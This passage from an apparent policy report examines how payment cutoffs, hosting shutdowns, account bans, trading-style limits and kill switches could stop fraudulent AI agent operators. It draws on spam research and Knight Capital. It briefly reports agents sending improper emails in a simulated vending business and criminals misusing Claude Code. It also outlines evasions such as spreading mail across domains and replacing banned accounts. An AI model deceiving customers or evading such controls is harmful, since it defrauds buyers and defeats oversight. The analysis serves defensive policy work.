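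Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but only if prosecutors can prove intent. Faster detection protects buyers even if it deters no one. If the authorities had a 5% chance of stopping the operator each month, the scheme would last 20 months on average and cost buyers about $4 million. With a 40% chance, it would last two and a half months on average and cost them about $500,000.

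## Cutting off payments, hosting and access: lessons from spam

A regulator that cannot collect a fine may still be able to stop an operator by getting a bank, web host or model provider to drop it. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers measured how well this approach worked against email spam. The results depended mostly on how quickly spammers could replace what they had lost.

### What spam earned

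In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam without their owners' knowledge, to measure how many spam emails lead to a sale. Storm's controllers sent instructions to these computers through other infected machines, called proxies. The researchers ran eight proxies of their own and altered the instructions passing through them, so that emails Storm would have sent anyway linked to a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy could not take payments, so the researchers counted a sale whenever a visitor reached the purchase page.

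In 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million pharmacy emails through these proxies. The emails brought about 10,500 visitors and 28 sales, or one sale per 12.5 million emails. The sales would have been worth $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's activity, which suggests that the whole campaign took in about $7,000 a day.

It is less clear how much of that was profit. A pharmacy typically paid the spammer about half of each sale, which came to about $1,370 here. Hiring someone to send the 350 million emails, at the going rate of just under $80 per million, would have cost about 20 times that. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, and that their profits were thin enough for new defences to hurt them. But 28 sales is a small sample, and the researchers warned against applying their sales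 rate to other campaigns.

If each of the invented operator's 5,000 agents sends 50 emails a day and makes two $20 sales a month, it sells once per 750 emails. Computing costs about $4,700 per million emails, nearly 60 times what spammers paid for sending. With total costs of $10 a month, an agent breaks even at one sale per 3,000 emails. The operator can therefore absorb some extra costs, but the business would fail if small businesses learned to ignore its pitches as thoroughly as people ignored pharmacy spam.

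### Following a sale to the bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites with automated browsers and grouped them by the business behind them. Most of the shops belonged to "affiliate programmes", which handled payment and delivery and paid independent spammers a commission. The researchers then tried to buy 120 items. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and the researchers' card issuer could see which bank was collecting the money.

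One order placed through a spam email involved companies in at least six countries. The email advertised Viagra and linked to a domain registered in Russia. The server that looked up the domain's numerical address was in China, and the shop's web server was in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey and the seller's bank in Azerbaijan. The goods arrived from India ten days later.

The 76 purchases went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the advertised goods, weighted by the volume of spam. This assumes that all the shops in an affiliate programme used the same bank, which was true of the test purchases with two small exceptions.

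| What the spammer needed | Concentration in 2010 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 in bulk, within minutes |
| Web hosting | One company hosted just over 10% of the web servers | From about $30 a month, on demand |
| Merchant account | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | Five days to several weeks, setup fees and the loss of money held by the old bank |

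A merchant account lets a business accept cards. The bank that provides it must cover disputed charges if the merchant disappears, so it checks risky merchants before accepting them. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, *Priceless*, 2012). A shop taking $1 million a month could therefore have $600,000 held back after six months, and lose all of it if the bank closed the account over a complaint of criminal activity.

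Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the few foreign banks that served spammers. A handful of test purchases could keep the list of banks up to date faster than spammers could open new accounts. The researchers expected political resistance, but noted that American card issuers already blocked some online gambling payments the same way.

### McColo and later shutdowns

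McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the servers that controlled six major networks of infected computers. Complaints to the company had achieved nothing. On November 11, 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation, as Clayton (2009) recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*

Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year's spam, reports an immediate 70% drop in spam, while Spamhaus measured about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus suggests that the lowest estimates came from companies that counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers supports this explanation, because the amount of mail stopped by the provider's blocklist fell more sharply than spam as a whole.

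Spam began rising again after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). The computers sending it were still infected and only needed somebody to send them commands. When McColo briefly got back online through another carrier, they started sending spam again within hours.

Later shutdowns reduced spam for less time. In June 2009 the FTC obtained a court order that took another host, 3FN, offline. Spam recovered in less than a month, and after the shutdown of Real Host it recovered in two days, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Spammers had presumably learned not to depend on a single host. Four months of reduced spam was an excellent result for one newspaper investigation, but an operator of AI agents who knows this history will keep copies of them elsewhere.

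### Closing merchant accounts

McCoy and colleagues tested whether payments were the weak point. Over two years they followed 25 affiliate programmes selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software, and completed 429 purchases through 30 banks. From November 2011, owners of the copied brands began targeting the sellers' merchant accounts. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit and send the evidence to the card network. The network identified the seller's bank, which had to act or risk a fine.

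The researchers obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days. They then compared what happened to sellers who lost an account after a complaint with what happened to those who lost one without a complaint.

| Next purchase after an account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint against a pharmacy (32) | Complaint against a software seller (16) |
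|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| Did not succeed | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints forced most pharmacies to change banks but did not noticeably drive them out of business. Software sellers were much more likely to stop taking orders, although that result rests on only six accounts. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the persistence of one large software maker, which had pursued every seller and every new account they opened, so a bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost at once. A participant in a forum for the counterfeit software trade wrote that "The sun is setting on the OEM era" and reported a week later that all the programmes had closed.

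That was not quite true, because two programmes survived by dropping the complaining company's products. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of its products, and other software makers had not joined the campaign.

The pharmacies also adapted by screening customers. Fourteen phoned customers to check orders, and some demanded identity documents, which made test purchases harder but also drove away real customers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Sellers also disguised their business from the card networks, for example by labelling it as a grocery shop. The share of pharmacy transactions with a false label rose from about 10% in 2010 to close to 70% in the last two months of the study.

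Action against payment accounts has also worked against businesses that knock websites offline for a fee. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that it limited what these businesses could do and made accepting payments riskier for them.

A regulator could use the software maker's method against the invented operator, making another test purchase whenever a new merchant account appeared. The regulator would have to do this work itself, because no brand owner has a reason to pursue a false promise of expert review. The card networks would also have to treat that false promise as seriously as counterfeiting.

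### Cases against payment firms

Card networks can discipline banks, but some payment companies help dishonest merchants avoid their checks. The FTC has begun to pursue these companies too. In March 2026, Mufarrige described this as an addition to the agency's long-standing work against fraudsters.

In June 2025, the British company Paddle agreed to pay $5 million and accept a permanent ban on processing payments for tech-support telemarketers (FTC, 2025). Paddle sells other companies' software in its own name, so customers' payments go through its accounts. The FTC alleged that this gave deceptive foreign companies access to the American card system. One of them, Restoro-Reimage, had paid $26 million in March 2024 to settle FTC charges (Insurance Journal, *FTC Fines Payment-Processor Paddle $5 Million for Alleged Support of Schemes*, 2025). Paddle must screen its merchants, monitor their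 transactions and report suspicious activity (ConsumerAffairs, *Paddle to pay $5 million, faces permanent ban from processing payments*).

The FTC pursued the merchant first and the payment firm 15 months later. The same sequence would suit a proven pattern of misuse by agents. But both companies settled, so no court tested the evidence against either.

Cliq, a payment processor formerly called CardFlex, accepted a court order in 2015 over allegations that it processed payments through shell companies and stand-in owners, causing more than $26 million in harm, according to Orrick's *FTC reopens case against payment processor for violating 2015 order* (2026). In January 2026 the FTC asked the court to hold Cliq and two executives in contempt for violating that order. It sought at least $52.9 million for consumers, a ban on both executives and a receiver to oversee the company.

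On May 13, the judge found all three in contempt and ordered them to pay $6.5 million, the FTC (2026) reported. The violations included processing payments for merchants on a card network's list of high-risk businesses, according to Orrick's *Court imposes $6.5M sanction on payment processor for allegedly enabling high-risk merchants* (2026). The sanction is about an eighth of the minimum the FTC requested. The ruling concerns duties that Cliq accepted in its own settlement, so it does not establish that every processor has the same duties.

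In September 2026 the FTC also asked for public comment on advertising platforms and impersonation scams, in which a swindler poses as a trusted business, official or celebrity. The request imposes no duties, but the comments can supply evidence for a later rule. Platforms have a financial reason to tolerate some of these advertisements. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad.

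### Where agents are vulnerable

Nobody has yet repeated the spam studies with AI agents, so the following comparison is a set of estimates.

| What the agent needs | Concentration | Time to replace it | Risk to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with a model provider | A few companies lead, but open-weight models are a substitute | Minutes to hours | Low if the ban covers one customer |
| Computing | Low, unless the agents depend on one platform | Hours | High if a whole host goes offline |
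| Card payments | Two networks dominate, but many firms provide accounts | Hours to weeks | Low for one account, high for a whole category |
| Marketplace account | High in some trades | Minutes for an account, months for good reviews | New sellers look like banned ones returning |
| Email and messaging | A few companies run most inboxes, but sending services are plentiful | Minutes for an address, weeks for a trusted domain | High for anyone who writes to strangers |

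The hypothetical operator earns about $5,000 a day. If its model provider closed the account, the operator could enter another provider's API key in its software or switch to an open-weight model, and would probably lose less than a day's profit. It does not need the best model to write a generic $20 report. Switching might be harder for agents that break into computer systems, because a weaker model might fail at the task.

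Losing a host would cost the operator somewhat more. Recreating 5,000 agents at iLands' starting balances would cost $15,000 to $50,000. An operator that rents ordinary servers can restart from saved copies within hours. Disconnecting iLands would stop an operator that depended on it, but it would also stop tens of thousands of other people's agents.

Payments still look like the best target. If the operator takes in $200,000 a month and its bank holds back 10% for six months, the bank is holding $120,000 when it closes the account. A week without sales costs another $35,000. The total of $155,000 is slightly more than a month's profit.

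That calculation uses conditions from 2011, and opening an account has since become much easier. Processors such as Stripe let small businesses sign up online and often start taking cards the same day, without holding back 10%. An operator who replaced its account in one day, with no money held back, would lose only about $5,000. It is still hard to find a person with a bank account whom the payment firms have not already rejected. Card networks keep a shared list of merchants whose accounts a bank has closed for reasons such as fraud, and an entry normally lasts five years. The operator therefore needs a new name on each application, whether borrowed, bought or stolen.

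Marketplaces could hurt an operator that relies on good reviews, but the invented operator sells by email. Email providers can limit it by refusing mail from domains without a good record. Since 2024 Gmail has required senders of more than 5,000 messages a day to its users to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing for marketing and keep complaints low. Even if all 250,000 of the fleet's daily emails went to Gmail users, the operator could stay below that threshold by spreading them across a little over 50 domains, which would cost about $500 at $10 each. Carriers can block calls from agents that phone people, but robocalls have exposed weaknesses in call blocking.

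### Account bans by AI companies

Model providers already ban customers for fraud and hacking. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The company banned the accounts, built a detector for similar activity and shared technical details with the authorities. The same report described a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram that used Claude to help romance scammers write to their victims and had more than 10,000 monthly users. Banning a customer who resells access to a model can therefore interrupt many scammers at once.

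OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. Some ran scams, including one that offered people high pay for trivial online tasks and then asked them for money.

These selective reports help identify methods of misuse but are weak evidence that bans work, because the companies rarely know whether a banned customer moved to a competitor or an open-weight model. After McColo was taken offline, outsiders could measure how far spam fell and how quickly it recovered, but no comparable public measure exists for scams run with AI agents.

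Evidence suggests that customers banned by an AI company can return quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It found that one network of resellers had run more than 20,000 accounts at once, replacing any that Anthropic banned. The companies were well funded, but a scammer could buy access from the same kind of reseller.

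Attacking the supply of fake accounts can work better than banning them one by one. Researchers working with Twitter once bought about 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers for roughly $5,000, or four cents each, and used them to learn how sellers registered accounts in bulk. Twitter then suspended millions of accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later only 50% were. Google (2015) reported that it had made its own accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market by studying the businesses behind bulk registration. That increase would matter little to an operator who pays cents for an account, but more to one who also needs a verified identity and a working card.

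A provider should keep the customer's instructions and payment details when it closes an account. The ban costs the operator only a day's profit, and the regulator needs those records to make its case.

### The risk of excluding lawful businesses

Cutting off a business can ruin it before anyone has proved wrongdoing. Two companies took McColo offline without a court order. Few people sympathized with McColo, but an honest seller can be cut off in the same way. A merchant on the card networks' list may struggle to get another account, and generally only the bank that listed the merchant can have the entry removed.

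Americans have argued about this since the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point in 2013. The department tried to stop consumer fraud by investigating the banks and payment processors that gave suspected swindlers access to customers' accounts. It sent subpoenas to more than 50 of them. In an early case, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million over its work for a payment processor whose clients included online payday lenders.

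The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had earlier published a list of 30 types of merchants it associated with high risk. The list included payday lenders and sellers of firearms and pornography as well as obvious frauds such as Ponzi schemes. Republicans in Congress accused the government of using banks to destroy lawful industries it disliked. The Justice Department replied that it was pursuing fraud, and an internal review in 2015 found no misconduct. The FDIC's inspector general concluded that the agency played only a minor part in the operation, but that its list created the impression that banks should avoid these merchants. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017.

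A bank that ignores an unusual number of disputed payments helps a fraud continue. But a bank cannot easily tell which lenders in a suspect category are honest, and if serving the category brings subpoenas, it may drop them all. A warning about "businesses run by AI agents" could have the same effect. If 0.5% of agents were abusive, closing every agent's account would cut off 199 legitimate agents for each abusive one.

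The US Constitution also limits how officials can pressure payment firms. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a classified ads site that carried sex ads, and both did so within days. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), an appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop, finding that he had used threats to suppress lawful speech along with any unlawful ads. A regulator can still send a payment firm a court's finding of fraud, but it should not hint that it will punish the firm for serving customers whom no court has examined.

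### Moving to crypto

An operator that loses its card payments can ask customers to pay in cryptocurrency. Some counterfeit software sellers tried Bitcoin in 2012, but McCoy and colleagues found that it did not work. Stablecoins are easier to use than Bitcoin was then, and agents can pay one another with them automatically. But many of the small businesses that buy the invented operator's reports by card would probably abandon the purchase if they had to use cryptocurrency.

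Ransomware gangs have collected large sums in cryptocurrency because their victims badly need their data back, but people don't need a generic research report that urgently. Cutting off card payments should therefore work better against deceptive selling to people than against extortion or trade between agents. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can also freeze coins at a particular address, but only if somebody identifies the address before the operator moves the money.

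### Safeguards

After the dispute over Operation Choke Point, the FDIC told banks in 2015 to assess customers individually rather than refuse whole categories. It also required its staff to put in writing, with reasons, any recommendation that a bank drop a customer. In August 2025 a presidential order went further and told bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" in ways that could lead banks to reject lawful customers. Neither measure prevents a bank from closing an account over evidence of fraud.

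For contracts made since April 2026, the UK generally requires payment firms to give customers 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account. A firm can act sooner in some cases, including when it suspects serious crime. This exception is necessary because the hypothetical operator would make about $450,000 in 90 days. But mistakes are also most likely under this exception, since a customer suspected of crime may get no explanation.

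In the Santa Clara Principles, first published in 2018, civil society groups called on online platforms to tell users why they lost an account, let them appeal to a person, and publish how many accounts they close. AI companies could adopt the same practices. The number of successful appeals would be especially useful, although a low number could mean either that few accounts were closed by mistake or that honest users had given up.

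A temporary hold on payouts does little harm to an honest seller. Suppose a processor holds a seller's money for 14 days and asks for the name of the expert who checks its reports. An honest agent earning $40 a month would have about $19 held, and its owner could name the expert in one email. The invented operator would have more than $93,000 held and could not name an expert, because it has none.

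## Limits set in advance and emergency stops: lessons from automated trading

Closing an account or holding back a payout stops an agent only after it has started to cause harm. Financial markets move too fast for such measures alone, so their regulators also require checks that can stop an order before it reaches an exchange, and ways to halt trading when those checks fail.

### The flash crash

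On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then mostly recovered. The SEC and the CFTC concluded that the steepest fall came after a fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and resold them to each other within seconds. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

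The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had software that paused trading if pending orders were about to move a price too far. The software paused trading in these futures for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Most individual shares had no such protection, and the market never fell by the 10% that then triggered a general halt. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

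Heavier penalties would have prevented little of this. Navinder Sarao's spoofing contributed to the fall, but the authorities did not accuse the fund of breaking any rule, and it had nothing to gain from selling into a collapse.

### Checking orders before they reach the exchange

The SEC had proposed a preventive rule in January 2010, before the crash. Only members can trade directly on a stock exchange, so everyone else needs a broker. Some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code. In the riskiest version, called "naked" access, the broker did not check the orders beforehand, although it was legally responsible for every trade under its code.

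The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders per second. If each order is for 300 shares at $20, the program enters orders worth $720 million in two minutes. A broker that has to honour those trades could fail and cause others to fail, and fining it afterwards would not help them.

Under the resulting Market Access Rule, the broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself. Its system must reject any order that the customer is not allowed to place, that would exceed a limit, that has an implausible price or size, or that looks like a duplicate. Staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. At least once a year the broker reviews the whole system, and its chief executive certifies that the system complies with the rule.

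The broker must control these checks itself and cannot rely on a customer's promise to be careful. It can delegate particular checks only to another registered broker that is better placed to make them.

### Knight Capital

About a year after the rule began to apply, Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

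One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight updated it for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on August 1, 2012. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally used a counter to detect when it had completed a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

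In late July, Knight installed the new code on the program's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg. It had no counter to stop it, so it kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

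Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost an average of roughly $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

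Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Between about 8:01 and 9:30, when the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. Technicians then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which switched on Power Peg there too.

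Knight settled in October 2013 for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The mistake had already cost Knight $460 million, a loss that a second technician with a checklist might have prevented. The penalty was less than 3% of that loss, so it can hardly have added much deterrence.

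The chief executive's certificate had not helped either. It stated that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, when it should have stated that Knight's controls complied. The chief executive had not noticed the difference and believed the controls were adequate.

### Who can stop what

In the EU, trading firms must have similar controls even when they trade with their own money. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU. American exchanges also have controls that apply to everyone, no matter who caused the problem.

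| Control | Who holds it | What triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule checks (US) | The broker | An order that exceeds a limit, looks wrong or repeats another | The system rejects the order |
| Hard block (EU and UK) | The trading firm, and also the broker if a client trades through its connection | Too high a price, value, volume, number of messages or number of repeated trades | The system blocks the order, and a trader cannot override the block alone |
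| Real-time monitoring (EU and UK) | The trading firm | Signs of disorderly trading | Staff receive an alert within five seconds |
| Kill function (EU and UK) | The trading firm, with a backup at the exchange | An emergency, or a suspension by the exchange or regulator | Cancels any or all orders that have not yet traded |
| Price band for one share (US) | The exchanges | The price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
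| Market-wide circuit breaker (US) | The exchanges | The S&P 500 index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | Trading stops for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |

The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It gives people time to think but also locks out traders who have done nothing wrong, so its thresholds are high and most pauses are short.

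ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, explains what regulators expect from firms' own controls. If a program splits a large order into small ones, the firm must check the running total as well as each piece. That check would have caught Knight's fault. Firms must test a program before they use it and again after any material change, which can include retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

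The briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks, which only warn the trader. The difference mattered at Citigroup in May 2022, when a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of that, but the trader dismissed a pop-up listing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible, and the rest of the order went to a trading program. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and European markets fell briefly. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

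### Do firms comply?

The basic controls seem to be widespread. All ten firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which trade with their own money, had adequate pre-trade controls. Testing was weaker. Some firms simulated only a narrow range of market conditions, and those that used another company's algorithms relied on that company's tests. In some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders.

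The FCA's sample of ten firms was small, and its review started from their self-assessments. If one firm in ten had inadequate controls, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time. The FCA's follow-up was also light. It asked two firms for formal assurances that they would improve and had made no further data requests by September 2025 (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). A wider EU review in 2024 found that most firms had pre-trade controls, but ESMA describes their practices as often divergent and "not always robust".

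A firm's limit can also be too high to matter. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in 2016 over violations of the Market Access Rule. It had set a limit of 5 million shares per order for one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day.

Recent American penalties have been small and often for poor supervision. In April 2026 Great Point Capital, a Chicago broker, accepted a $250,000 fine without admitting the findings (FINRA, 2026). It had set its spoofing alerts so narrowly that they missed some suspicious trading, and nobody reviewed junior staff's decisions to dismiss alerts. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Alternative Trading System for AML and Supervision Failures* describes a $550,000 settlement with a trading venue whose written procedures did not cover spoofing.

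Great Point's other failure is more relevant to agents that sell by email. One of its representatives sent customers more than a thousand emails with misleading or exaggerated claims about investments, and supervisors marked every one "compliant". Requiring a person to approve an agent's messages would achieve just as little if that person approved everything.

### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

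The SEC's rule does not cover futures. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, short for automated trading, which would have required risk controls at trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges. Firms would have had to test their algorithms, and some that traded only for themselves would have had to register. They would also have had to keep their source code and show it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, without a subpoena.

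The last requirement, letting the CFTC inspect source code without a subpoena, was the most controversial. The CFTC could already inspect a firm's business records this way, and an investigator who wants to know why a program sold into a falling market has good reason to read the program. Firms replied that ordinary records describe past trades, while source code shows how a firm will trade in the future and may be its most valuable asset. A subpoena would let them object in court before handing it over. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, agreed with them and pointed out that hackers had stolen data from other government agencies.

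A revised proposal in November 2016 would have limited registration to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. The commissioners would have had to approve each demand for code, but the proposal still did not require a subpoena. It stalled after Giancarlo became acting chairman in January 2017, and the CFTC withdrew it in June 2020.

In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted three short principles for futures exchanges. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must subject every electronic order to pre-trade controls, and must report significant disruptions. They can choose the details, and trading firms have no new duties. Since the large exchanges already had such controls, the principles probably changed little in practice.

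A regulator of AI agents could avoid much of this fight because it has less need for source code. An honest agent and a dishonest one can run on the same code and model. The regulator would learn more from the operator's instructions, the agent's logs and any test results. Some operators will call their instructions trade secrets too, but a regulator can ask for them in a particular investigation without making every firm keep them ready for inspection.

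### Caps on messages and spending

A host or email service could cap how many messages an agent sends. But the invented operator's agents send only 50 emails a day each, so a limit per agent would have to be below 50 a day to affect them. As with a trading order split into small pieces, the limit needs to apply to the total. A cap of 1,000 emails a day for the whole fleet would cut its monthly sales from 10,000 to about 40, and its monthly revenue from $200,000 to $800.

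The host can enforce such a cap only if it knows which agents belong to the same operator, which agent registration and shared payment details can reveal. The cap would also need exceptions, because an honest shop may send its newsletter to 100,000 people who asked for it. The host could raise the cap for customers who have proved their identity and attract few complaints.

Spending caps protect people from their own agents' mistakes. If a shop's purchasing agent gets stuck and keeps ordering the same printer paper, a $100 daily limit means the shop loses at most $100 before somebody checks the account the next day. A working limit would have protected Knight in much the same way. The payment standards for agents already let customers set such limits, but the limits do not stop an agent from taking money from others by lying.

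### Testing before release

A developer could run its agent through several hundred simulated sales and check every claim the agent makes against the facts. If the agent invents an expert in 1% of conversations, a test of 300 conversations would have only about a 5% chance of missing this. A far smaller test would have been enough in the simulated vending business, where 12.6% of the agents' emails were improper.

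Deciding when to test again is harder, since an edit to the operator's instructions can matter as much as a new model. A dishonest operator could pass the test with honest instructions and change them the next day. Developers cannot repeat the full test after every edit, so they would also need to check some of the agents' real messages.

Trading firms often start a new algorithm with a few small trades and watch them closely. A host could likewise limit a new customer to 100 emails until somebody has read a sample of them.

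### A responsible manager

Financial regulators want to know who is responsible inside a firm. British firms must assign responsibilities to named senior managers, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* cites a rule requiring people who design trading algorithms to register.

This would add little for a one-person operation, where the only candidate is the operator. It would help more at a company like iLands, which claims to have tens of thousands of agents, because one executive would be accountable for their limits. Knight's defective certificate suggests that a signature is weak evidence that controls work, so a regulator could instead ask the executive to demonstrate them, for example by halting a group of test agents while an inspector watches.

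### A power to suspend

The host can usually stop an operator's agents fastest. If it buys the agent software from another company, it should be able to stop the agents without that company's permission. ESMA already expects this of firms that use outside trading algorithms.

The trigger should also count complaints across the whole fleet. At one complaint per 200 sales, hardly any of the invented operator's agents will ever receive three, but the fleet receives three in about two days. A fixed number alone would be unfair to large honest sellers, who get more complaints because they have more customers, so the host should also consider the complaint rate.

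Stopping everything at once can create new victims. A kill function cancels orders that have not yet traded, but it would not have rid Knight of the shares it had already bought. Similarly, halting an agent does not recall emails it has sent or deliver reports that customers have paid for. CMS's *FCA Mills Review early indications for AI development in financial services* asks whether a firm could suspend an agent without disrupting its regulated services. For agents that sell, the host could block new pitches first and let refunds and deliveries continue.

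A regulator could also order a suspension itself. Because the order would come before anyone had proved a violation, it should expire after a few days unless a court extends it.

### Where the comparison fails

Every order for a listed share passes through a broker or another member that the exchange can identify and disconnect. Email has no such gateway, so an operator can run an open-weight model on a private server and have it email anyone whose address it finds. The Market Access Rule works because customers have few ways around their brokers, but a hosting company that imposes strict caps may only drive its worst customers to one that doesn't.

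Checks are also easier in trading. Each order states a price and a quantity, and a computer can compare both with a limit in a fraction of a second. It cannot check in the same way whether a human expert read a report. Even in trading, these limits catch accidents better than deceit. A spoofer whose false orders are each worth $50,000 could stay below any reasonable limit, so regulators still need audit trails and prosecutions to deal with spoofing.

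Circuit breakers are the hardest control to copy from automated trading, because commerce by AI agents has no single price whose collapse could trigger a halt. They may be more relevant where AI agents trade in financial markets. Burges Salmon, a law firm, quotes an official describing simulations that study what makes agents follow one another and whether faulty models might require a market-wide stop.

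A seller needs a payment firm to take cards, much as a trader needs a broker, so payment firms are the closest match to a gateway. They could enforce limits on a new seller's total receipts. Britain's regulator of payment firms has now warned some companies that build agents that they may also need a licence.

### The FCA's statement of November 24

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, is addressed to financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that an agent that only provides information may not need authorisation. If it moves money, arranges loans or makes investment decisions, the company behind it has to work out which of these activities require the FCA's permission. Some products will need permission at launch, and others may need it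 later as they develop.

Companies cannot avoid this by calling themselves technology providers. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation. Licensed firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others. The FCA also asked them to consider whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent, and who would be liable if something went wrong.

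The statement applies existing law and creates no new licence for AI agents. But the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, their authority to act for customers, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (November 30, 2026) reports that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and has given firms examples of good and poor practice.

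Much of this thinking comes from the Mills Review, an FCA study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review argues that customers should be able to give an agent limited authority that others can verify and the customer can withdraw. Sheldon Mills, who led the review, wants the FCA to have greater powers. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* reports that he also asked the government to examine whether the FCA's rules should cover use of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

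### Weighing the case for licences

Licensing makes a regulator's case much simpler to prove. Carrying on a regulated financial activity in Britain without authorisation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The FCA would have to show what the business did and that it had no licence, but not that it deceived anyone. It can also refuse an unsuitable applicant before any customer loses money, and withdraw a licence later.

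None of this would apply to the invented operator, because selling research reports is not a regulated financial activity, except perhaps when the reports advise customers to buy particular investments. Requiring a licence from everyone who sells through an agent would cover the operator, but it would also cover every honest freelancer who uses one.

The cost would fall mainly on small companies. Suppose a licence costs $50,000 in fees, legal advice and staff time. The invented operator, whose profit is about $150,000 a month, would cover that in ten days. A start-up with 500 customers paying $5 a month would need 20 months of revenue to cover it. Lighter rules for small firms help only some of them. Britain has a simpler regime for payment firms that handle less than €3 million a month, but it excludes firms that initiate payments from accounts held elsewhere, as many personal agents would.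 A payment fraud the size of the invented operator's, at $200,000 a month, would also fall below that threshold.

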